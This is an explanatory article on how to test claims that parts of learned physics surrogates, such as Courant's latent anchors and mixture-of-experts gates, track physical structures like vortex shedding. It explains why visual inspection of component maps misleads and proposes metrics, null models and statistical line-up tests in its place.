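# Testing Whether Parts of a Learned Physics Model Track Physical Structure: The Limits of Visual Inspection and the Metrics That Could Replace It

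## What does it mean for part of a learned physics model to track physical structure?

A surrogate is a neural network that predicts how a physical system behaves, in place of a numerical solver. The solver divides space and time into small steps and solves the governing equations, which can take days or months for climate or turbulence. The surrogate learns from the solver's inputs and outputs, or from observations, and then makes predictions in a fraction of the time. It inherits the limits of the simulations it learned from, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, and adds its own approximation error.

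The routine use of surrogates is most advanced in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learned forecasts operationally in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, their errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables, though they tend to under-predict tropical cyclone intensity. Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, Google DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the outset, while conventional models initially forecast one towards southeastern Louisiana.

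Accurate forecasts do not show what a network has learned. Duraisamy (2026) argues in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* that weather is a favourable case for surrogates, because the training data are already a smoothed version of the atmosphere and the usual error scores reward large-scale patterns. In other flows, a surrogate can have a very low average error and still misrepresent the thin layers and sharp fronts that control stresses and dissipation. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, give trust, debugging and the discovery of new concepts as reasons to look inside a network. Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that scientists want to know why a system behaves as it does, which an accurate prediction may not tell them.

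Researchers usually look inside a trained network by plotting the activity of one separable part as a map over the physical domain. Below, "component" means any part that can be plotted this way.

### The parts that people interpret

Some surrogates compress thousands of mesh points into a few dozen vectors of numbers, called latent tokens, do most of their computing on those tokens, and expand the result back into a full field. They compress and expand using attention, which computes each output as a weighted average of many inputs. Plotting one token's weights at every point in space gives that token's map.

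*Transolver* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant called attention slices, in which the network gives each mesh point a set of weights, one per slice, that sum to one. Each slice then becomes a token, the weighted average of the points assigned to it. A slice need not be a connected region. On a model of a car, for example, the windshield, licence plate and headlight fell into the same slice. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that slices group points by physical state, and support this interpretation with coloured plots.

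A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much each one contributes. In the simplest version, described in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), the gate takes a time and a position and returns a weight for every expert, so several experts can share a complicated region while one handles a simple region alone. Larger models activate only a few experts at once. The gate in *NESTOR* (2026) selects 2 of 6, plus one that is always on. It selects experts both for the whole input image and for single tokens, but only the token-level choices can be mapped across the image. In *Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* (2025), the gate selects 4 of 16 experts, and its weights reveal which type of equation the input came from, but this result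 doesn't establish where in a flow each expert is used.

Tokens, slices and experts belong to the surrogate itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which a researcher trains afterwards on the surrogate's internal activations. The motive is that single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, while particular combinations of neurons may respond to one. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, a weather surrogate from Google DeepMind. If $v$ is the vector of activations at one location, the sparse autoencoder computes

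$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\alpha + b .$$

The first formula encodes $v$ as a much longer list of numbers, $\alpha$, and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. The second uses those $k$ numbers to compute $\hat v$, a reconstruction of $v$. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to bring $\hat v$ closer to $v$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction called a feature, and the matching entry of $\alpha$ is that feature's activation at that place and time. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, applied this method to Walrus, a surrogate with 1.3 billion parameters for many kinds of fluid-like systems. They rewrote 2,816 activations in terms of 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. The training objective doesn't refer to vortices or storms,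 so finding any physical meaning in the features requires comparing them with physical structures after training.

### The cylinder wake and Courant

Flow past a circular cylinder is a standard test case in fluid dynamics. Friction brings the fluid to rest at the cylinder's surface, and the thin zone in which it slows down is the boundary layer. The disturbed fluid downstream is the wake. The wake's behavior depends on the Reynolds number, $\mathrm{Re} = UD/\nu$, where $U$ is the speed of the incoming flow, $D$ the cylinder's diameter and $\nu$ the fluid's viscosity. *Clustering the Flow* (2026) gives the thresholds. Below about 40, the flow is steady and symmetric. From about 46, the cylinder sheds vortices alternately from its two sides, forming a regular pattern called the Kármán vortex street. Near 189, the flow becomes three-dimensional.

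A Reynolds number of 90 therefore gives a two-dimensional, periodic flow with one dominant frequency, $f$. The Strouhal number, $fD/U$, expresses this frequency in dimensionless form. *Chaotic dynamics of two-dimensional flows around a cylinder* (2023) reports a Strouhal number of about 0.165 at a Reynolds number of 100. At that value, the incoming flow travels roughly six cylinder diameters in each shedding cycle.

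Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026) built *Courant*, a surrogate whose components are meant to be legible to engineers, and this flow is their main time-dependent example. Their 200 simulations cover cylinders of various sizes and positions. In the wake they analysed, the cylinder sheds vortices at 0.0222 cycles per second, or one cycle every 45 seconds. *Courant* predicts ten steps of 10 seconds each, a little over two cycles.

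The network begins by picking 64 points on the mesh, each as far as possible from those already picked, so the points are spread over the domain before any training. Each point has its own latent vector of 128 numbers, a latent anchor. An encoder fills the anchors with information from the mesh. A processor then advances them in time with a learned rule for their rate of change, and the anchors exchange information at every step. Finally a decoder computes the velocity at any position $x$ by asking how much weight each anchor should have there:

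$$w_{h,k}(x)=\frac{\exp s_{h,k}(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{64}\exp s_{h,j}(x)} .$$

Here $s_{h,k}(x)$ is a learned score for how well anchor $k$ fits position $x$, and $h$ labels one of three parallel attention heads, each with its own scores. The softmax function converts these scores into weights. With only three anchors and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

The weights are never negative and sum to one at every point, so they form a partition of unity, which numerical analysts use to blend local approximations into one smooth field. But softmax guarantees this property for any scores, including those of an untrained network. Sixty-four anchors with a weight of 1/64 everywhere also form a partition of unity, without dividing the domain into regions. Kumar and colleagues also describe the weights as having compact support, meaning that each is zero outside a limited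 region. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so this can hold only approximately, and someone has to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero.

Because the decoder applies no nonlinear step after the weighting, the predicted field $\hat u$ splits exactly into a constant and one contribution per anchor:

$$\hat u(x)=u_0+\sum_{k=1}^{64}\delta_k(x),\qquad \delta_k(x)=W_{\mathrm{out}}\sum_{h=1}^{3} w_{h,k}(x)\,W_O^h W_V^h\,\tilde z_k .$$

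The vector $\tilde z_k$ is the normalised content of anchor $k$, and the $W$ matrices, which stay the same after training, translate it into a velocity. (Kumar and colleagues print the inner sum as running over $k$; it has to run over the heads.)

Even an exact split of the prediction into an offset and anchor contributions is not unique. Suppose there is one head, and let $v_k$ be the velocity that anchor $k$ supplies before weighting. Since the weights sum to one, adding any constant $c$ to every $v_k$ and subtracting it from the offset $u_0$ leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, if two anchors have $v_1=1$ and $v_2=3$, with $u_0=0$, then choosing $c=-1$ changes them to 0 and 2, with an offset of 1. The total is the same at every point, but the first anchor now contributes zero everywhere. The training loss depends only on the total, so it is the same for both versions. This matters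 for the published pictures because they show the anchors with the largest contributions, and the choice of $c$ can change which anchors those are.

Kumar and colleagues claim that the contributions "tile the domain" and that the anchors follow coherent structures (patterns, such as vortices, that hold together as they move). They identify one anchor with shedding just behind the cylinder, one with shedding further downstream and one with the boundary layer. They also report that the frequency of the latent anchors matches that of the wake. In their limitations paragraph, they concede that the claims about spatial decomposition and temporal coherence "rely on inspection rather than formal metrics", which limits the claims' generality. Much of the case for the design rests on these claims because Courant is less accurate than Transolver on the cylinder flow, with an error of 0.17 against 0.13.

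### Four claims that one picture can seem to support

A map of one anchor's weights might show a bright patch behind the cylinder, with the caption "tracks vortex shedding". A reader who accepts the caption may be accepting up to four separate claims.

One is that the components divide space into distinct, compact regions. If they do, an engineer who finds an error in the predicted wake knows which components to examine, and might use a conventional solver for that region instead. However, components can divide space this way without tracking any physical structure, just as the squares of a chessboard laid over the flow would.

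A stronger claim is that a component matches a named structure, such as a vortex or a boundary layer. Supporting that claim takes knowledge from outside the network. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to what a science already knows. Scientists can check a matching component's behaviour against existing theory, and a component that matches nothing familiar is worth a closer look. Researchers rarely make this connection for attention weights. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), for example, cites a flow model whose predictions looked accurate, but whose developers did not investigate whether its attention followed vortices or boundary layers.

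To say that a component "tracks" a structure is also to claim that it keeps its role as the flow evolves, which a single frame cannot show. In Walrus, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found features whose pattern of activity changed completely from one time step to the next. Tracking is also harder for some structures than for others. A boundary layer stays on the cylinder, so even a map that never changes will keep matching it. A vortex moves, so an anchor assigned to one must either move with it or respond each time a vortex passes, and those are different roles. A component that did keep its role could be used to monitor long runs, a use that Kumar and colleagues have in mind for Courant's latent state.

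Another claim is that the model uses the component to predict in the way its label suggests. If so, a scientist could strengthen or weaken the component and know roughly how the forecast would change. They would also have more reason to trust the model in conditions unlike its training data. A match between the component and a physical structure does not establish this. MacMillan and Ouellette note that a feature active around hurricanes might only be detecting strong rotation at certain latitudes, without representing hurricanes more fully.

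Philosophers and neuroscientists have faced the same problem in studying brains. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish an internal state that carries information from one that the system actually uses, and observe that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient form and still have no effect on behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such states in image models that count objects. The count could be read from some late-layer tokens, yet replacing them did not change the answer. The paper also found the reverse in some middle-layer tokens, which changed the answer when replaced although little of the count could be read from them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, state the general rule that correlational evidence does not justify conclusions about what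 an intervention would do.

In Courant, whether the anchor labelled as a vortex helps to produce the next vortex depends on the processor, where all 64 anchors influence one another. The decoder makes this easy to overlook. Because it sums the anchors' contributions, deleting $\delta_k$ changes the predicted field by exactly $\delta_k$, so every anchor with a visible contribution is "used" in the last step.

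Establishing one of the four claims does not establish the others. A component can affect the forecast without matching any structure named in physics, and overlapping components can each match a structure without dividing space into separate regions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point. It distinguishes six levels of claim about features, from a quantity being statistically present in the activations to its having a causal role, and warns that evidence for one claim can end up being used to support another.

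### Metrics, reference structures and null models

To check any of these claims without relying on visual inspection, a researcher needs a metric, a rule that turns the comparison into a number that is the same no matter who applies the rule. Checking a claimed match also requires a reference structure, a physical object, region or process that the researcher defines independently of the component. For example, the reference structure could be the outline of a vortex computed from the velocity field, and the metric might be the share of area that the outline and the anchor's bright patch have in common.

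A score of 0.4, for example, still means little unless it is compared with the score an irrelevant map would get. A null model is a procedure for producing the scores we would expect if the component tracked nothing physical. Here, it could be as simple as sliding the anchor's map to random positions and measuring the overlap again.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used all three in their study of Walrus. Their reference was enstrophy, the squared local rotation of the fluid added up over the whole domain, which gives one number per time step. Their metric was the rank correlation between enstrophy and a feature's total activation, which is 1 when the two always rise and fall together. For the null model, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times and recomputed the correlations. The best feature scored 0.85, far above the threshold of 0.30 set by the shuffled data. But about 10% of the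 features, some 2,250, also passed that threshold, and they concluded that enstrophy does little to distinguish one feature from another. A total over the whole domain also could not show where in the flow any of those features was active.

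## How much of the evidence is pictures, and why can they mislead?

Many papers that claim to explain a neural network offer a few convincing examples and no measurement. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 606 papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new method for explaining a model, one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five tested the method with users.

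That count stops before most of the surrogates discussed here existed. Reviews of newer scientific and robotic models offer judgements rather than counts. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) surveys 232 works that build physical knowledge into robot learning, covering the literature up to August 2026. It describes their interpretability results as "often qualitative" and reports that the field has no standard metrics for them. Most of the works call a model explainable because its architecture is structured, without testing the explanation.

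*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba et al., 2025) makes 16 recommendations for models of physical systems. The last is that anyone who claims better interpretability should say which aspect has improved and give quantitative evidence. The paper also cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of machine learning for fluid equations, in which 79% of 76 papers claimed to outperform standard methods based on comparisons with weak baselines, and 94.8% of 232 abstracts reported only positive results. Those figures don't concern interpretability, but researchers who rarely report failed comparisons may be just as reluctant to publish component maps that match no physical structure.

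Some recent work pairs its pictures with numbers. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) presents a world model for robots, a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. Its figures project the network's latent vectors onto a plane and colour each point by a physical quantity, and an appendix measures how well a linear formula can predict that quantity from latent vectors that weren't used to fit the formula. All the panels but one use principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the vectors vary most and ignores the physical quantity. The held-out test matters most for the remaining panel, on a gear-assembly task, because it uses a supervised projection, which picks its direction with the help of the success labels. If each vector had 128 numbers and there were only 100 examples, such a projection could almost always separate "successes" from "failures" even if the labels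 had been assigned by coin toss, but it would fail on new examples.

### Heatmaps and counts in expert-based solvers

Mixture-of-experts solvers provide both kinds of evidence. *NESTOR* selects experts for each token, or small patch, and also for the whole input. The paper tabulates how often each expert is chosen for the whole input on four datasets. On the shallow-water equations, two of the six experts receive 99.74% of the selections. On a diffusion–reaction system, a different pair receives 78.77%. Both shares are well above the 33% that any pair would receive if all six experts were chosen equally often.

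The evidence that the patch-level experts specialise by region is a figure of heatmaps. The paper concludes from these that the experts have "distinct region-specific activation patterns" and capture local correlations in the physical field. It doesn't define the regions independently, so there is nothing to compare the heatmaps with. The training loss also includes a penalty when a few experts receive most of the patches, so some division of the patches among experts is likely whatever the physics.

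In an ablation, the researchers removed the patch-level experts and retrained the model. They report that average error rose from 0.0173 to 0.0197. However, the six errors they list for the full model average 0.0190, which reduces the benefit from 0.0024 to 0.0007. Either figure would show only that the extra experts improve accuracy, which they could do without dividing the flow into physical regions.

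*Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training* tests whether the gate's choices in its model, MoE-POT, identify which dataset an input came from. The researchers trained the model on six datasets and, for each one, averaged the 16 probabilities that the gate assigns to its experts. They then matched each new input to the dataset with the closest average. In the network's second block, this identified the right dataset 97.7% of the time. On inputs from a low-viscosity flow, accuracy rose from 2% after 50 passes through the training data to 80% after 150 and 100% after 250.

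A number like this is easier to challenge than a heatmap. A reader can compare it with guessing, which would achieve 17% if all six datasets count equally, but 58% if every test input counts equally, because 1,000 of the 1,720 test inputs come from one dataset. A reader can also question what the gate is detecting. The datasets have different numbers of variables, and the researchers fill the unused channels with a constant, so the gate might separate equations by the filler. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the datasets contain the same equation and the same variable at different viscosities, and with an accuracy of 97.7% the gate can rarely confuse them.

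A third solver shows how much a picture can depend on a technical choice. *Mixture of neural operator experts for learning boundary conditions and model selection* (Deighan, Actor and Patel, 2025) combines experts that work on a periodic domain, where the left edge joins the right and the top joins the bottom. The gate receives only a position, expressed as two angles. In a test problem on a disc, the partitions were asymmetric when the gate received the raw angles, but symmetric and fitted to the disc when it received their sines and cosines.

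The likely reason is that a raw angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 where the edges meet, so the gate receives very different values for neighbouring points on either side of the join, even though their sines and cosines are nearly equal. This is a good reason to prefer the sine and cosine encoding, which Deighan and colleagues say gives more consistently interpretable partitions. But they could recognise the better partition because they already knew that the problem was symmetric. In an unfamiliar flow, a researcher who tried only one encoding could mistake its effects for physical structure.

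Deighan and colleagues then applied the method to turbulent flow between two walls. The gate gave more weight to one expert near the walls and to another in the middle of the channel. Judging by eye again, they observe that the transition between the two roughly follows the flow speed. But average velocity in a channel rises from zero at the walls to a maximum at the centre, so any weight that increases smoothly with distance from the wall will resemble it. The gate also does not take the flow as input, so its map is the same at every moment and cannot follow an eddy.

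### Choosing which components to show

Kumar and colleagues show the decoded contributions of only eight of Courant's 64 anchors in the main text, chosen for having the largest norm or peak. They plot attention weights over time for only the three anchors they label, which they call representative.

A few good matches are to be expected among 64 maps even if none of them tracks anything. Suppose that an unrelated map has a 5% chance of looking aligned with a given structure, such as the near wake. The expected number of apparent matches is

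$$64\times 0.05 = 3.2 .$$

If the maps are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96,$$

and the probability of at least three is 63%. The anchors' weights sum to one at every point, so they are not fully independent, which affects the two probabilities but not the expected number. Allowing more than one possible label makes matches easier still. With three candidate structures and a 5% chance for each, a map has about a 14% chance of looking like at least one of them, and the expected number of matches rises to nine. The 5% is only an assumption, but the true rate would have to be far lower before three good-looking anchors out of 64 became surprising.

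The choice of picture also includes which simulation and frame to show. Courant's test set contains 30 simulations, each with ten predicted frames, which makes 19,200 anchor maps. Picking one needn't be dishonest, since someone looking for a clear illustration will stop when they find one.

A fixed rule, such as showing the largest contributions, removes the researcher's discretion but can still favour certain places. At each point, the anchors' contributions must add up to the predicted velocity minus a constant offset. Kumar and colleagues rescaled each velocity component to zero mean and unit variance across the data. The cross-stream velocity is close to zero over much of the channel but large around the cylinder and in the wake, so after rescaling the contributions must add up to large values there. Ranking anchors by the size of their contributions will therefore tend to pick ones near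 the cylinder and wake, whether or not any of them tracks a vortex.

The selection effect is larger in the figure that supports the frequency claim. Kumar and colleagues ran the model for 40 steps from one starting state and computed each anchor's power spectrum, which shows how strongly the anchor oscillates at each frequency. They then displayed the seven anchors with the most power at the shedding frequency and the three with the least. They state this rule and say it is meant to illustrate the contrast between anchors that carry the shedding signal and those that do not.

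But the rule would produce a contrast from pure noise. In the simplest kind of spectrum, the power of a random series at any one frequency follows an exponential distribution. If its mean is 1 and there are $n$ independent series, the expected power of the $j$-th strongest is

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{(j)}]=\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}.$$

With $n=64$, the seven strongest average 3.15 and the three weakest average 0.03, a ratio of about 100. Kumar and colleagues used a method that averages several shorter spectra, which would reduce the ratio, but not to 1. The contrast between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that some anchors specialise in shedding. The proportion of all 64 anchors whose spectra peak at the shedding frequency would be more informative.

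Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). A common way to label a neuron in BERT, a language model, is to read the sentences that activate it most. They found that the top sentences from one collection of texts could suggest a simple concept, while those from another collection suggested a different one for the same neuron. Each collection covered only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any proposed label on several datasets.

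The equivalent for a surrogate is to test a label on several flows. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim about anchors that follow transient features to "a single rollout", meaning one run of the model. This limit matters because Courant selects new anchor points from each mesh, and the mesh changes with the cylinder's size and position. The twelfth anchor might be behind the cylinder in one simulation and near the inlet in another, so a label that fits it in one run may not fit it in another.

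### What the plot, the network and the data add

Colour scales can make a weak pattern look strong. With 64 anchors, the average weight is 1/64, or about 0.016. If an anchor's weight varies only between 0.015 and 0.018, plotting software that stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest will show a bright patch on a dark background. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same map would look blank.

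The apparent size of a patch depends on the threshold used to draw it. If a weight falls away from its centre as $e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r$ is distance, the patch where it exceeds a threshold $t$ has area $2\pi\ln(1/t)$. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 makes this area 3.3 times as large, so a patch that fits inside the near wake at the higher threshold could also cover the cylinder at the lower one.

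In one figure, Kumar and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by colouring each point according to the anchor with the highest weight there. They report that this divides the domain into "compact, contiguous regions, each governed by a single latent anchor". Some of that pattern follows from the plotting rule, which gives every point exactly one colour, so the regions cannot overlap even if the weights do. The highest weight can also be small. With 64 anchors, it can be barely above 0.016 while the other 63 supply nearly all of the prediction. "Governed" would be a fair description if the highest weights were close to 1, but the colours don't show whether they are.

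The architecture encourages compact regions too. Courant converts each position $x$ into a list of 128 sines and cosines, $\gamma(x)$, and an anchor at point $p$ starts out as $\gamma(p)$. The similarity of two such lists is

$$\gamma(x)\cdot\gamma(p)=\sum_{r=1}^{64}\cos\big(2\pi\sigma\, b_r\cdot(x-p)\big),$$

where the $b_r$ are frequency vectors that start out random and $\sigma$ sets their scale. At $x=p$ every cosine equals 1 and the sum reaches its maximum of 64. As $x$ moves away, the cosines fall out of step and mostly cancel. So before any training, an anchor resembles the positions close to it more than those far away. The encoder and decoder then apply learned transformations, which could weaken this preference or strengthen it.

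Kumar and colleagues say they chose the anchored design because it promotes localised features. The design should therefore produce compact patches even though, as they emphasise, no term in the training loss rewards local support. Finding such a patch is weak evidence that the network has discovered a physical region.

Their two steady-flow problems also show this. The contributions looked less compact there, so they trained versions with a Gaussian window that concentrates each anchor's attention around a centre, which made the patches visibly tighter. With the window in both encoder and decoder, the error went from 0.18 to 0.17 on a centrifugal pump and from 0.097 to 0.11 on a branched pipe. The pictures of the pump looked more like a division into regions, even though its physics was the same and the accuracy had hardly changed.

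The anchor labelled as the boundary layer may instead track distance from the wall. Courant's decoder receives each point's distance from the nearest boundary as an input, and removing that input raised the error on the cylinder flow from 0.17 to 0.21. A weight that depends on this distance could be concentrated near the cylinder's surface however thick or thin the boundary layer is. A picture at a single Reynolds number cannot show whether the anchor responds to the slow-moving fluid or to the nearby wall.

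Smoothness in the data also makes accidental matches more likely. Neighbouring cells in the cylinder mesh have nearly the same velocity, so its roughly 2,000 cells give far fewer than 2,000 independent chances for a map and a structure to disagree. If the domain amounts to only eight independent blocks, a structure fills two of them, and an unrelated map is bright in two, the map and the structure will share at least one block 46% of the time and coincide exactly 3.6% of the time. With 2,000 independent cells, an exact match on a quarter of the domain would practically never happen by accident. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald encountered a version of this problem in time rather than space when many of Walrus's features correlated with the enstrophy of a shear flow.

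### When a convincing picture survives a broken model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) directly tested whether a picture depends on what a network has learned. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A random network has learned nothing about the objects in the images, so a faithful map should change. Some methods passed, including the simplest, which uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map as before.

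The maps that survived resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without training. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted and knows that the classifier's output was "bird" will readily assume that the outline was the reason. Nauta and colleagues report that Adebayo and colleagues warned of confirmation bias in this situation. The outline of a cylinder could mislead an engineer in the same way.

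Yona and Greenfeld later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task had confounded the original experiments. If the object is the only thing in the image, a map from a random network and a correct map may both highlight it. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original conclusions might reflect the tasks more than the saliency methods. The cylinder flow has a similar weakness as a test case. Nearly everything of interest happens at or behind the cylinder, so maps from good and bad models could easily look alike.

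In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues studied feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. By adding a small circuit to a network, they could make the resulting image show almost any pattern they liked without changing how the network processed ordinary photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process these synthetic images very differently from natural ones, so the images may not show how the networks normally behave.

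These experiments don't apply directly to Courant. A saliency map estimates what mattered, and a feature visualisation is an artificial input. Courant's attention weights are numbers that the decoder uses on real flows, so a plot of them can't misrepresent the decoder in the same way. Going from the plot to a caption such as "tracks vortex shedding" is still uncertain, because it depends on the viewer's judgement, as it did with the bird.

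Judging by eye also confuses how convincing people find an explanation with how well it reflects what the model does. Nauta and colleagues call these plausibility and correctness. An odd-looking explanation may come from a faulty explanation method, or from a good method applied to a model that works in an odd way, and a viewer can't tell which by inspection. Likewise, if the map for a surrogate's anchor cuts across the wake at a strange angle, the anchor may be irrelevant to shedding, or the network may represent the wake in an unfamiliar but effective way. A researcher who publishes only the tidy maps is therefore selecting for agreement with the textbook.

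Asking more people to look at the pictures doesn't necessarily help. Nauta and colleagues cite concerns that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expect over ones that better reflect the network. A panel of fluid dynamicists would probably agree that a patch behind a cylinder looks like vortex shedding, but that would only confirm how the patch looks.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that intuition is essential for building understanding but should be verified. They asked researchers to state hypotheses specific enough to be proved wrong. The caption "tracks vortex shedding" is too vague for that, because it would fit an anchor whether its bright patch moves downstream, stays still or flickers.

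## Can looking be made into a test?

The strongest case for inspection comes from statisticians. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, argue that an analyst who runs only planned tests risks a "missed discovery", by which they mean never learning that there was something else to find, rather than a test failing to detect its target. A researcher who scored Courant's anchors only for overlap with vortices could miss one that becomes active wherever the prediction is about to go wrong. A longer list of metrics would help only partly. Statisticians have written formulas for many features of scatterplots, such as "clumpy", "striated" and "stringy", but Buja and colleagues expect such lists never to be complete.

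Kumar and colleagues point out that engineers use physical intuition to validate results and diagnose failures, which is hard if a surrogate's internal process is inscrutable. They ask only for an internal organisation clear enough to support that work, not for a full account of the mechanism.

Numerical tests can also be too sensitive. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared such tests with people's readings of residual plots, which show the errors left after fitting a regression model. The tests too often rejected models whose faults were too small to matter. The same could happen with component maps. If a researcher treated the 2,000 cells of the cylinder mesh as independent, a correlation of 0.05 between a map and the flow would be statistically significant, even though nobody would see a match.

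Missed discoveries and puzzling failures are good reasons to look before deciding what to measure. A wrong guess does little harm at that stage because the engineer will go on to check it. But they don't justify believing a caption. The finding about sensitivity is relevant to whether looking can prove a claim, but the viewers in that experiment saw each real plot among others generated by chance, rather than on its own.

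### The line-up protocol

Buja and colleagues call this arrangement a line-up, after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick a suspect out of a row of innocent people. It has four steps:

1. The researcher states a null hypothesis and chooses a null model that generates data consistent with it.
2. The researcher generates 19 null datasets and plots each one exactly like the real data.
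3. A program puts the real plot at a random position among the 19 decoys.
4. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

If the real data are another draw from the null model, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking them, which matches the conventional 5% significance threshold. The viewer doesn't have to name the feature that stood out, so the test can detect patterns that nobody specified in advance. A wrong pick doesn't show that the null hypothesis is true.

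Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) add in *Graphical inference for infovis* that the person running the session shouldn't know which plot is real either. Researchers can test themselves once, if they haven't yet seen the real plot. Kumar and colleagues therefore couldn't be viewers for their published maps, and neither could anyone who has read their paper.

More viewers give a stronger test. If $K$ people choose independently, the probability that at least $k$ of them pick the real plot by chance is

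$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{K}\binom{K}{j}\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-j}.$$

Both papers print $P(X\le k)$, but the test should use the upper tail, $P(X\ge k)$. The probability of at least two correct picks out of five is 0.023, and the probability of at least three is about 0.0012.

However, viewers who see the same line-up are not fully independent. One of the 20 plots may contain a conspicuous blob by chance, and most people will pick it. Under the null hypothesis, that plot has a 1 in 20 chance of being the real one. If all five viewers always agreed, the chance of five correct picks would therefore also be 1 in 20, and they would provide no more evidence than one viewer.

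Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, allow for this by letting the plots differ in how much interest they attract. In the simplest version, a number $\alpha$ sets how evenly the plots share the viewers' interest, and the probability of exactly $j$ correct picks is

$$P(X=j)=\binom{K}{j}\,\frac{B(j+\alpha,\;K-j+19\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\;19\alpha)},$$

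where $B$ is the beta function. If $\alpha$ is very large, all plots are equally interesting and three or more correct picks out of five still have a probability of 0.0012. With $\alpha=1$ the probability is 0.0049, and it rises to 0.05 as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

The correction can matter in practice. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes a line-up in which 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot. The formula for independent viewers gives a p-value of about 0.0002, but the paper reports 0.0077.

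Giving each viewer a new set of decoys reduces the problem, because the result then depends less on which 19 decoys the null model happened to produce. But every viewer still sees the same real plot, and if it is striking by chance, it will stand out in every set. For a surrogate model, researchers could also make the real plot from a different simulation for each viewer.

Li and colleagues summarise experiments by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013) that compared line-ups with conventional tests on simple regression problems. Viewers detected the effect of a single variable about as reliably as a t-test, and did much better when contaminated data violated the test's assumptions. Majumder and colleagues still considered line-ups generally unnecessary when a suitable numerical test exists.

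Buja and colleagues also propose an exercise named after the Rorschach inkblot test. A viewer looks at plots from the null model, perhaps with the real plot among them, and reports any patterns. The share of null plots in which the viewer reports a pattern estimates how often they see structure that isn't there. Wickham and colleagues illustrate this error with nine histograms presented as people's accuracy at different tasks. One seems to peak at around 70%, which a viewer might try to explain, but all nine are random samples from a flat distribution. Researchers could show fluid dynamicists a few hundred null maps and count how many they would label as tracking a vortex. The measured rate would replace the 5% assumed for Courant's 64 anchors.

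### Decoys for a component map

Suppose researchers want to test whether one of Courant's anchors tracks vortex shedding in the near wake. The real panel shows the anchor's attention weights drawn over the velocity field at one moment. Each decoy shows a map from the null model drawn over the same velocity field.

The decoys should resemble the real map in everything except the property under test. They need the same mesh, colour scale and range of weights, bright patches of similar size and smoothness, and a blank disc at the cylinder, where there is no fluid. Shuffling the weights among the mesh cells would produce decoys that look like television static, and someone who knew nothing about fluids could pick out the one smooth map. Sliding the whole map sideways would keep it smooth but move the blank disc off the cylinder. In either case, a correct pick would not be evidence that the map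 tracks vortices.

Colour can also reveal which panel shows the real data. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) criticises displays that draw the real data in one colour and the null data in another, because the difference is then built into the design and viewers can't test it. A colour bar with different numbers on the real panel would cause the same problem.

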